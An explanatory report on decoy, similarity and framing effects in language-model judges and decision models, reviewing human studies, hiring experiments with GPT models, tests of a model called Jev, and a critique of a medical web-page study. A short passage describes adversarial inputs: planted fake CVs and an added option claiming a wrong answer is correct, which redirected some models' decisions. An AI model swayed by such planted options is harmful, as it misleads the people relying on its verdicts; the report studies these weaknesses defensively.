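# Reducing human-style cognitive biases in AI judges, and testing for them with methods from experimental psychology

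## Automated judges, cognitive biases and the decoy effect

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that people use to score, rank, label or choose between items, such as another chatbot's answers, search results, social media posts, job applications or products on sale. The judge receives the items as text, along with an instruction that states what to look for, and returns a number, a label or the letter of the preferred item. Researchers mostly study the practice as a way of grading other language models, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines it as the use of one model to evaluate another's output, typically against criteria such as correctness and relevance. The two main formats are pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks one of two items, and rubric scoring, in which it gives a mark on a written scale. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) traces the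 two formats to separate lines of work.

The main appeal of automated judges is their lower cost. Human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), while a model can read a million items overnight. The survey also lists recurring errors in these judges, including sensitivity to an answer's length and position in the list.

An LLM judge becomes an information filter when its verdicts decide what people or other systems see. Several such filters were in use or in development in 2026. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes one in App Store search, where language models label how well an app matches a query and the ranking system uses those labels. Tests with live users supported using the labels, which helped most with rare queries, where there is little user behaviour to learn from.

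Content moderation is a larger case. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed that the company wanted to hand over more than 90% of reviews for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Recruiters can use the same technology to shortlist résumés, and shopping agents compare products and recommend or buy one for a customer.

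### Cognitive bias and social bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect the answer. Psychologists coined the term for people. Applied to a language model, it describes only behaviour, meaning that changing an irrelevant feature of the input changes the verdict. Measuring this does not depend on whether anything in the model resembles human thought.

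Four such biases come up repeatedly in research on automated judges:

- Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a number or label seen beforehand. A judge that would give an essay 6 out of 10 gives it 8 after reading that an earlier reviewer gave it 9.
- Framing is a change of verdict between two descriptions of the same fact. A judge rates a treatment as safer when the text reports that 90 of 100 patients survived than when it reports that 10 of 100 died.
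- A position effect is a change of verdict that comes from the order of the items. A judge prefers the first of two answers, and after someone swaps them it prefers the other one, which now stands first.
- The decoy effect is a rise in one option's share or rating when someone adds an inferior option that resembles it. Psychologists also call it the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect.

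Social bias means treating people unequally because of the group they belong to, as when a recruiter marks down applicants because of their race, and it harms that group. Anchoring and decoy effects differ in that they can favour anyone, depending on what appears nearby in the input. The research literature often lists the two kinds together. *BiasScope* (2026), in reviewing earlier work, lists gender bias with authority bias, an undue deference to sources that look official. The two kinds need different tests, however. A test for racial discrimination changes the applicant's apparent race and holds everything else fixed, while a test for a decoy effect leaves each applicant's file alone and changes who else is on the list. The two can also combine, for instance when the gender of the inferior candidate used as a decoy changes the strength of the effect.

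In this report, debiasing means any change to the prompt, the procedure or the model that aims to reduce a cognitive bias. An audit is a planned test of a judge that makes controlled changes to its input and has rules for passing and failing.

### Three nurses

A hospital wants to hire one nurse for a job that requires two equally important skills, clinical decision-making and patient care. Candidate A has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, written (3, 6). Candidate B has the reverse, (6, 3). *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) used this example to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for decoy effects.

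These facts give no reason to prefer A or B, so a judge that faces the choice many times might pick each of them half the time. A third candidate, C, then applies with (2, 5). A has more experience than C in both skills. B has more than C in clinical decision-making but less in patient care (3 years against 5). C is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Researchers call C the decoy, A the target (the option the decoy helps) and B the competitor.

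How should the shares change? The standard answer comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed a rule for probabilistic choice in 1959. Luce's choice rule gives every option a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on offer:

P(A) = v(A) / [v(A) + v(B) + v(C)]

Let A and B each have weight 1 and let C, a poor candidate, have weight 1/12. Without C, the split is 50/50. Adding C raises the total weight to 25/12, so the shares become 48% for A, 48% for B and 4% for C. A and B each lose 2 percentage points. Under this rule, the odds of A against B equal the ratio of their weights, v(A)/v(B), whatever else is on the list. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

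A decoy effect looks different. The shares in the last column are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Candidate | Without C | With C, independence holds | With C, decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 6) | 50% | 48% | 60% |
| B (6, 3) | 50% | 48% | 36% |
| C (2, 5) | – | 4% | 4% |

The odds of A over B rose from 1 to 60/36, or about 1.67, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a candidate whom almost nobody wanted also raised A's share from 50% to 60%. This violates a weaker rule, regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) sets out both axioms and notes that any violation of regularity also violates independence, but not the reverse. For example, if the shares had been 50/46/4, the odds would have shifted toward A, violating independence,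 but regularity would still hold because neither existing candidate's share would have risen.

The change in log-odds is a convenient measure of the effect's size, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's. Here they rise from ln(50/50) = 0 to ln(60/36), about 0.51. The measure leaves out the choices that went to C and allows comparisons between cases with different starting points. If A had begun as a 70/30 favourite, the same shift of 0.51 would have produced a split of about 80/20 between A and B. The choice of measure matters when reading the literature because a gain relative to the competitor is not necessarily a gain in the target's own share. Researchers have called both results the "attraction effect", but only the second breaks regularity, as Castillo observes.

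An added option can carry real information that makes it sensible to change one's mind. For example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish will order the steak more readily once the menu also offers lobster at a higher price. This breaks regularity, but it follows from the diner's own rule about menus. The nurse example is designed to rule out this justification. The hospital has stated its criteria and their weights, the files list every relevant fact, and C's experience is no evidence about A's or B's.

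### Why an inferior option might help its neighbour

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first demonstrated the effect and offered several explanations, most of which are still under consideration. A decoy can widen the range of a dimension on which the target is weak. C's 2 years of clinical decision-making widen the range from 3–6 to 2–6, which may make A's shortfall against B look smaller. A decoy can also make one comparison easy. Choosing between A and B requires a judgment about trade-offs, but A is clearly better than C, so someone who wants to save effort may choose A.

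The result is similar if the judge compares the candidates two at a time on each skill and counts the wins. A beats B once and C twice, for three wins. B beats A once and C once, for two. Without C, A and B would have one win each.

A judge that simply adds up the years would behave differently, because A and B both total 9 and C totals 7. C is equally far below both, so it gives A no special advantage. The central claim of *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* is that a decoy works when people prefer the target to it more clearly than they prefer the competitor to it. Choosing numbers that appear to make an option a decoy does not guarantee this. The equal weights in the nurse prompt imply that the judge should add the years, so a judge that still shifts toward A is probably doing something other than following the instruction.

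The decoy effect is distinct from two related effects. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. If a twin of A applies, also with (3, 6), the twins may split A's half and leave B with 50%, whereas Luce's rule would give each of the three a third. This violates independence but not regularity, and it lowers the share of the similar option, which a decoy would raise. In the compromise effect, an option gains by becoming the middle one. A candidate with (1, 8) is no worse than A overall but is more lopsided, which makes A look balanced by comparison. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found all three effects within a single perceptual task, in which people picked the largest rectangle.

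The attraction and compromise effects differ in structure, despite their similar names. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) analysed a rule that averages attention across attributes and credits each option for its full rank on every attribute. The rule produces the attraction effect but provably cannot produce the compromise effect. Evidence that a judge shows one effect is therefore weak evidence that it shows the other.

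### The human record

Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality score of 50, the competitor cost $2.60 and scored 70, and a typical decoy cost $1.80 and scored 40. Different groups of students saw different sets of options, and the target's share was higher with the decoy than without it in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average. Only about 2% chose the decoy.

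The size of the effect depended on where the decoy was placed. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weak dimension raised the target's share by 13 percentage points. Those that only added a level on its strong dimension raised it by 4, and those that did both, as nurse C does, raised it by 8. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much smaller, with the target's share at 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attributed this to students repeating their earlier answers.

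Dozens of studies then confirmed the effect, most of them with the same kind of material, but in 2014 two groups challenged all of this research. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or recognise, and found no attraction effect in any. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. Adding the diluted drink lowered the share of regular grape from 53% to 39%, the opposite of an attraction effect, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

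The more informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. When a gamble's chance of winning appeared as a percentage, a decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28%. When the same chance appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. For television sets, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number, but did not raise it when quality was shown in a photograph. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes, 11 of which gave reliable effects. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions also weakened the effect in that study.

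Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect depends on certain conditions, and that studies that don't meet them are likely to find little effect. People must not already have a strong preference between the two main options, must be able to notice that the target beats the decoy, and should not differ too much in how they weigh the attributes. The decoy must also not provoke a strong reaction of its own, as a mouldy apple might. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the effect harder to refute, since almost any failure can be blamed on an unmet condition. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues tested the effect with choices between films, designed to satisfy all the conditions, and found an effect of zero.

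The best recent laboratory evidence suggests that the attraction effect is real but depends on format. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their analysis in advance and tested 2,293 people on six products under 24 combinations of display and order. The effect appeared in 23 of them. Overall, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor, a log-odds of 0.41, which is not far below the invented figure for the nurses. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.

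The results varied by product. Two products were taken unchanged from an earlier experiment that had already shown large effects, and these gave significant results in 20 of the 24 conditions. Three products with newly written values gave significant results in only 11. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing materials for their past success may have inflated the result. Anyone who tests a machine with well-known decoy problems faces the same problem.

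The effect is even smaller outside the laboratory. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain and inferred from each day's sales which bottles were available. It compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated. When the cheaper wine beat the average of the other bottles on both price and quality, the log-odds of choosing it rose by 0.08. When the better-rated wine did so, the log-odds of choosing the cheaper one fell by 0.04. These are shifts of one or two percentage points, and the effect almost vanished among frequent wine buyers, which fits the condition about prior preferences. The study could not observe which bottles shoppers looked at, so a decoy that shoppers notice may have a larger effect.

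A text model that compares candidates or products often receives a short list of options with a number for each attribute, the format that produced the largest effects in people. A filter that reads full résumés or web pages works in conditions closer to those in which the human effect faded. Human hiring decisions are a partial exception. Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 experiment by Slaughter and colleagues that found attraction effects when evaluators watched candidates on video, with no numbers. Models still have to be tested directly, since a model may share the human result for different reasons or not share it.

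### Why a biased filter matters more than a biased reader

An automated filter applies one model and one prompt to every case, so its errors tend to favor the same kind of candidate. A recruiter who falls for a decoy makes one bad shortlist, and some of these errors cancel out across many recruiters, who may weigh skills differently or read the files in a different order. With the illustrative shares above, 10,000 hiring decisions like the nurse example would give 6,000 jobs to candidates like A and 3,600 to candidates like B, whereas an unbiased judge would give 4,800 to each.

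A Meta employee told the Guardian that automated systems work faster than people and so can make mistakes at a greater scale, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both statements can be true. An average error rate counts mistakes without regard to their direction, so a system can have a lower rate than people while making the same mistake every time.

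The other difference is that people can exploit a predictable error. Decoys can turn up by accident, for instance when a database holds an applicant's old CV alongside the current one, or when a search step designed to miss nobody brings in weak candidates. People can also plant them. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a recruiter with this bias, human or automated, gives applicants a reason to send in two CVs, a real one and a fake that is slightly worse in every respect. If many applicants did so, the pool would grow and its average quality would fall, which would make the recruiter's job harder even apart from the bias. Removing duplicate CVs by applicant name would stop the crudest attempts, but not an applicant who submits the weaker CV under someone else's name.

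## Choice experiments that add an irrelevant option

The most direct test for a decoy effect is to have a model choose from a list, then choose again with one option added. Since only the list changes, any change in the relative odds of choosing the original options, beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, comes from the added option. The design can also distinguish the attraction effect from the similarity effect, because they predict opposite shifts when the added option is similar to one of the original options but worse.

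### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

The three nurses come from one of six hiring tasks that Valkanova and Yordanov gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024. The tasks for a full-stack developer, a welder and a house cleaner also used years of experience for both qualifications, with the same numbers. For a mechanical engineer and a social psychologist, one qualification was a degree. The target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's and 2 years.

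In separate prompts, each model chose between the target and the competitor, and then among all three options. Language models tend to favour certain positions and letters, so Valkanova and Yordanov ran every prompt in all six possible orders and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 returned the probabilities behind its answer, which gave the choice shares directly. GPT-4 did not, so they drew 100 answers per order, or 600 per condition. They measured the change in the target's own share, so any positive result violates regularity.

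The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and, by a statistically significant amount, for five of the six with GPT-4. The effect was larger on average with GPT-4 and varied more from job to job. It also varied widely with the order of the candidates. In one order of the nurse task, with the decoy listed first and the target last, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy. A tendency to pick a particular position cannot explain the overall rise, because averaged over all orders it would give each candidate half the choices in a list of two and a third in a list of three, which would lower the target's share.

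The one null result, GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, depended on the decoy's qualifications. Valkanova and Yordanov measured the bias with every possible combination of qualifications for the decoy, and the target's share rose significantly when the decoy engineer had the same degree as the target instead of a lower one. In general, a decoy that was worse than only one of the other two candidates, the target or the competitor, helped that candidate, while a decoy that was worse than both had little influence. Phantom decoys, candidates who were better than the target but had no work permit, also tended to help the target, though less consistently. GPT-4 showed signs of the compromise effect as well.

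Gender changed the results even though the prompt conveyed it only through "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, and in two jobs a male decoy lowered a female target's share. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. In half of the jobs, though, the decoy worked better when it and the target were both of the gender stereotypically associated with the job. Valkanova and Yordanov relate this to comparability, since a decoy is easier to compare with the target when the two are alike, even in irrelevant ways.

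They also tried a long warning that defined the decoy effect, worked through an example with three candidates for an interpreter's job, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another in every respect. The average bias did not change significantly in either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist and slightly increased it for other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no reliable difference either. With only six jobs to compare, these tests could have missed a moderate benefit. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, so the models could not write out the recommended comparisons.

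### Later models

Both of those models are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports decoy tests on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, each assigned a "conscientious" personality. With the same prompt, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 15% to 38% in GPT-4o but lowered it from 34% to 14% in GPT-4o-mini. Because of the assigned personality, these figures are a poor guide to how either model behaves by default.

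*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. In repulsion, an inferior option lowers the share of the better one beside it. All four effects appeared in the models, though at somewhat different decoy positions than in people. The models also remained sensitive to context when they gave suggestions or listed pros and cons. Because attraction and repulsion are opposite outcomes, a test with one decoy position could find either, or neither, in the same model. In people, changing the layout of the options on a screen can also cancel or reverse the effects (*Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects*, 2023).

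*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether newer models still show decoy effects. It tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. The study varied a line of context, for example presenting the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary one, but did not add a third option. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often with the indulgent context. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity. The result is weaker evidence of bias than a decoy effect would be, because some of the cues are arguably relevant, as a person buying a treat may well want the better product. Still, it gives little reason to assume that scale or reasoning has removed decoy effects.

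### A pre-registered test of Jev

The largest experiment of this kind tested Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe announced in September 2026. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, which cost about $7 in total. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the first measurement.

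The task was to label customers' messages to a bank, requests to a virtual assistant, and news articles. For each text, Rajput and colleagues took the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run, B. They then asked Jev to choose between A and B, and again among A, B and an added label, C. The main analysis covers 647 texts on which Jev had given both A and B at least 5% in the preliminary run, about a quarter of the total. The outcome is the log-odds of A over B:

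L = ln[(P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005)]

The small constant keeps L finite when Jev returns a probability of zero, which it often does. The shift, ΔL, is L with the added label minus L without it, and it is zero if independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. ΔL is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, as is the 0.51 in the nurse example.

Identical calls to Jev usually return slightly different probabilities, so ΔL would rarely be exactly zero even if the added label had no effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every list twice and computed

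y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

where n₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option list and n₂ the difference between the two runs of the two-option list. Suppose that the true shift is 0.20 and that random noise adds a variance of 0.01 to each L. The expected value of ΔL² is then 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, which would suggest a shift of about 0.24. Each n is a difference between two noisy values, so its expected square is 0.02, and half the sum of the two squares is also 0.02. Subtracting this leaves 0.04, whose square root is the true shift of 0.20. The correction works whatever the noise level of each list, as long as the noise is independent from call to call.

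The table gives results for the bank and assistant messages. The first column of figures is the typical size of the shift in either direction (the root mean square after noise correction), with the range across the two sets. The second is the average shift toward the correct label when the added label came last.

| Added label | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift toward correct label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
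| From an unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every kind of added label moved the odds by more than noise could explain, including labels from unrelated topics that received at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split into about 55/45, and a shift of 0.52 nats turns it into about 63/37. On the bank messages, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% when repeating an identical call. Overall accuracy hardly changed because changes for the worse and for the better roughly balanced, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

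The added label mostly drew probability away from the wrong answer it resembled, which is the direction of the similarity effect. If Jev had shown an attraction effect, the label would have helped that wrong answer, giving a negative number in the last column. The average was +0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12), and the shift grew to 0.18 when the added label came first in the list.

This result rejects attraction for look-alike labels, but those labels are not decoys like nurse C. Labels differ only in how well they fit the text, not in separate skills as the nurses do, so a label that fits worse than A and B is clearly worse than both. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of true dominated options and of regularity to future work. Their result is therefore compatible with the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody has yet shown how Jev would choose among the nurses.

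### Near-copies and the clone test

Rajput and colleagues used the paraphrases, which they call clones, to distinguish between two theories of choice. Under Luce's rule, a clone gets the same weight as the original, so the pair takes a larger share of the choices and every other option's share falls. Under elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. A clone shares almost all its features with the original, so the two survive or drop out together and then split the original's share, while an unrelated option keeps its own. The table applies both rules to Jev's average probabilities.

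| Option | Before | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 65.6% | 48.8% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong label | 34.4% | 25.6% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Paraphrase of wrong label | – | 25.6% | 17.2% | 12.4% |

Jev's choices fit neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects. The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wrong label, where that theory predicts half. The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.37 nats, which is between the zero predicted by Luce's rule and the ln 2 (0.69) predicted by elimination by aspects. Under the criteria fixed in advance, this result counted as "intermediate".

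Breaking independence of irrelevant alternatives is an advantage here, because a system that obeys it can fail badly when a list contains duplicates. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) added paraphrases of one wrong option to the lists given to other decision models. Five paraphrases reduced the accuracy of one model, Laya-421M, from 88% to 56%. When a customer asked about the interest rate on a credit card, Laya gave the correct label a probability of 91%. After five rewordings of "find a nearby cash machine" joined the list, that probability fell to 17%, and the combined probability of the cash-machine labels rose from 3% to 82%.

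For a model that scores each option separately, Ahmmed and Tuhin found that dividing each option's weight by an estimate of how many near-copies it has partly solves the problem. This raised accuracy with five paraphrases from 57% to 74%. On Laya, the same correction fixed none of the 32 decisions they examined, because Laya reads all the options together and the copies had already altered the scores. The right standard therefore depends on the kind of option added, since an unrelated option should leave the odds between the others unchanged, whereas a copy should share its original's probability.

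Ordinary language models that judge answers show a milder version of the similarity effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, gave four of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, menus of two or three chatbot answers and collected 138,400 judgments. Some menus contained answers from two siblings (versions or sizes of the same chatbot) and one outsider. Others replaced one sibling with an unrelated chatbot of about the same strength. The siblings took choices from each other, so the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the sibling that stayed on the menu were higher when the other sibling was also there, by 0.10 on average and for every judge.

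Much of this may come from pooling different prompts in the figure. For example, a judge might follow Luce's rule on each of two prompts. On the first, both siblings have weight 3 and the outsider has weight 1. On the second, both siblings have weight 1 and the outsider has weight 3. When the options are one sibling and the outsider, each wins half the time overall. After the second sibling is added, the outsider's average share is 37% and the first sibling's is 31%, although the odds between them have not changed on either prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues compared judgments within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12. Rajput and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the shift separately for each text.

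### Scoring each option separately

If an added option distorts the choice because the system reads it alongside the others, reading each option alone should prevent this. Rajput and colleagues tested the idea by asking Jev one yes/no question per option and taking the option with the highest probability of "yes". Added options then changed the ratio between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats, which met their target for stability. But accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when Jev chose from the same lists, and they had set a limit of 2 points in advance. With 128 options the gap was larger, with 69% accuracy for separate questions and 85% for choosing from the list.

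Training can recover most of that loss. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, to score each option without seeing the others. They also trained versions of both models on the same data to read the whole list. Scoring options separately was as accurate as reading the whole list for Qwen and 0.9 points less accurate for Gemma. On a benchmark not used in training, the gap was about 4 points. This suggests that Jev's loss came largely from not being tuned to turn yes/no answers into a choice, and less from scoring options separately.

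Separate scoring also protects against some deliberate manipulation. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named a wrong answer as the correct one. That option redirected between 3% and 55% of decisions under the other methods they compared, but none under theirs. Because the model never compares options, however, it cannot handle "none of the above", and duplicates still take probability from every other option, as Luce's rule requires. For a hiring filter, the first drawback may matter little if the criteria are explicit, and removing duplicates beforehand deals with much of the second.

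Whether a model shows a decoy effect, and how strongly, depends partly on the procedure developers use to get an answer from it, which helps explain why the size of the effect differs so much between systems. Rajput and colleagues also tested two small local models. An added option moved the odds by only 0.01–0.03 nats in Kev-4B, which scores each option independently, and by 0.70–1.10 nats in a base model from the Qwen family, which had the full list in its prompt. Jev fell between them. Teng and colleagues could change 11.7% of the trained Gemma model's decisions with a well-chosen irrelevant option when it read the whole list, but none when it scored the options separately.

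### Other biases in Jev

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev in several classic bias experiments, though not a decoy test, and collected 41,500 responses. Its choices mostly looked good. In a sunk-cost problem, for example, Jev refused to put more money into a bad project in all 2,000 responses. But its probabilities were less stable, and mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing from 1% to 6–7% in the original version of the problem and from 0% to about 9% in a reworded version.

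Framing had a larger effect. In a choice between a certain and a risky outcome, Jev almost always chose the certain one, but describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points. In a reworded version, the same change lowered it by 11 points. Such shifts matter when software acts on the probability. If a system handles a request automatically at 80% or above and otherwise sends it to a person, a drop from 83% to 77% means a person handles the request, even though the top answer is the same.

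Jev also showed some anchoring. It was given the sum of two dice before it read about a shoplifting case. The sentence implied by its answers was 0.30 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3. In the experiment with legal professionals that inspired this one, the difference was about 2.5 months.

The order of the options mattered only in some tasks. Rajput and colleagues found almost no tendency to favour the first label when they averaged over all their texts. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' problems, however, reversing the order of two safety programmes cut the share of responses that chose the more effective one from 99.6% to 65.6%.

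In the starkest result, Jev correctly applied a rule of probability in all 500 responses to a famous version of a problem and broke it in all 500 responses to an edited version. The rule is that two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Across 30 further scenarios, Jev was wrong 54% of the time. The famous version may have been in Jev's training data, although the experiment cannot establish this. Decoy tests that reuse well-known products and numbers raise the same doubt, and rewording them is an easy precaution.

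### Longer lists and fuller documents

The experiments so far used short lists and descriptions, while real filters often process longer ones. Valkanova and Yordanov described each applicant by only two qualifications, and Rajput and colleagues gave Jev only the names of the labels.

Longer lists made Jev less stable. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats with 4 options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Accuracy fell from 85% to 81% at 255 options. Padding with labels from the same subject did less harm. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that ordinary language models pick early options more often as lists grow. A filter that ranks hundreds of items may therefore have a position bias that a three-item decoy test would not reveal.

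The effect of a decoy is harder to predict when options are described more fully. There is some evidence that decoys still work on web pages. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch that found decoy effects in agents shopping through a graphical interface. But a product page tends to state prices and ratings plainly, whereas a model reading résumés or articles has to infer what each one offers. It may not detect that one is worse than another in every respect, which would weaken the decoy, much as photographs did for people. On the other hand, long documents contain many incidental similarities, any of which could link a weak item to a stronger one, as a shared pronoun did in the hiring experiment. The short-list results don't show which of these matters more, so they can't be used to estimate the size, or even the likely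 direction, of the effect on a filter that reads whole documents.

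## The decoy experiment on medical web pages

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked people and nine language models to rate the credibility of whole web pages about COVID-19, sometimes with an obviously false page among them. They concluded that the false page led models to rate other misinformation as more credible, and that this happened across more conditions in models than in people. They therefore called for debiasing AI agents and for audits informed by psychology.

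The data support the narrower conclusion that a page's rating changed with what else the model had read. The reported pattern depends heavily on whether the model could see its own earlier ratings, and two rows of the main results table appear to contain another model's figures.

### How the experiment worked

Liu and He took three yes-or-no questions from a public dataset on health misinformation, in which outside experts had validated the answers. The questions were whether monoclonal antibodies can cure COVID-19, whether ACE inhibitors and ARBs (two kinds of blood pressure drug) can make it worse, and whether hydroxychloroquine (an antimalarial) can treat it. They chose specialised topics so that few participants would already know the answers. For each question, they fixed four search queries with ten results each, for a total of 40 pages.

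The experiment used the top three results for each query. One page, the target, contained misinformation, and another gave correct information. The third was a decoy written to look obviously false or, in the control groups, a random article. The decoy and the target covered the same narrow subject, such as hydroxychloroquine's effect on symptoms, while the correct page covered a related one, such as its effect on hospital patients. To widen the gap between the target and the decoy, Liu and He added details, such as the names of medical centres and the number of people in a trial, to the target's snippet (the short summary shown in a list of search results).

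The human part had 540 usable participants, all native English speakers without professional medical education. They formed 12 groups of 45, one for each combination of question, condition (decoy or control), and order of the top results. Each person worked through all four queries on one question, opened at least three articles per query, and rated each article's credibility before leaving it. The median participant finished in about 12 minutes, or roughly a minute per required article.

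Liu and He tested nine models, three each from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest released in July 2024. They told each model to act as an information searcher with no medical expertise. They gave it the titles and full texts of the three articles and asked it to rate the credibility of each on a five-point scale, ignoring relevance and giving no explanation. They ran each prompt 45 times to match the 45 people in each group.

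They used two versions of the task. In the single-query version, the model saw only the three articles for one query. In the session version, it worked through all four queries in order and could see the earlier queries and its own ratings, nine of them by the fourth query. They used only the session version for the comparison with people, who also went through four queries in a row.

### Rises and falls in the target's rating

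With the decoy present, most models rated correct pages highest on average and usually rated decoys lowest. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated correct pages clearly above the target on all three questions. In the control groups, some of the other models rated correct pages about monoclonal antibodies below the misinformation.

Liu and He measured the decoy effect by comparing the target's average rating with and without the decoy, for each model and question. They counted a decoy effect only when the rating was significantly higher with the decoy. With nine models and three questions, each version of the task has 27 comparisons. The counts in the table come from their printed results.

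| Version of the task | Target's rating rose | Target's rating fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session memory, all nine models | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Session memory, without Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Each query judged alone | 6 | 8 | 13 |

With session memory, rises outnumbered falls by three to one, which supports the claim that the decoy usually helped the target, although it hurt the target in five cases. When the models judged each query alone, significant falls outnumbered rises. Liu and He correctly report that decoy effects were much rarer in this version, but the falls matter as much as the missing rises. If the decoy had simply become weaker, most of the 27 results should have shown no change, with one or two significant by chance. Instead, fourteen were significant, in both directions.

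The text also calls two of the eight single-query falls decoy effects (Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Haiku on the first question), although a fall does not meet the paper's definition of a decoy effect.

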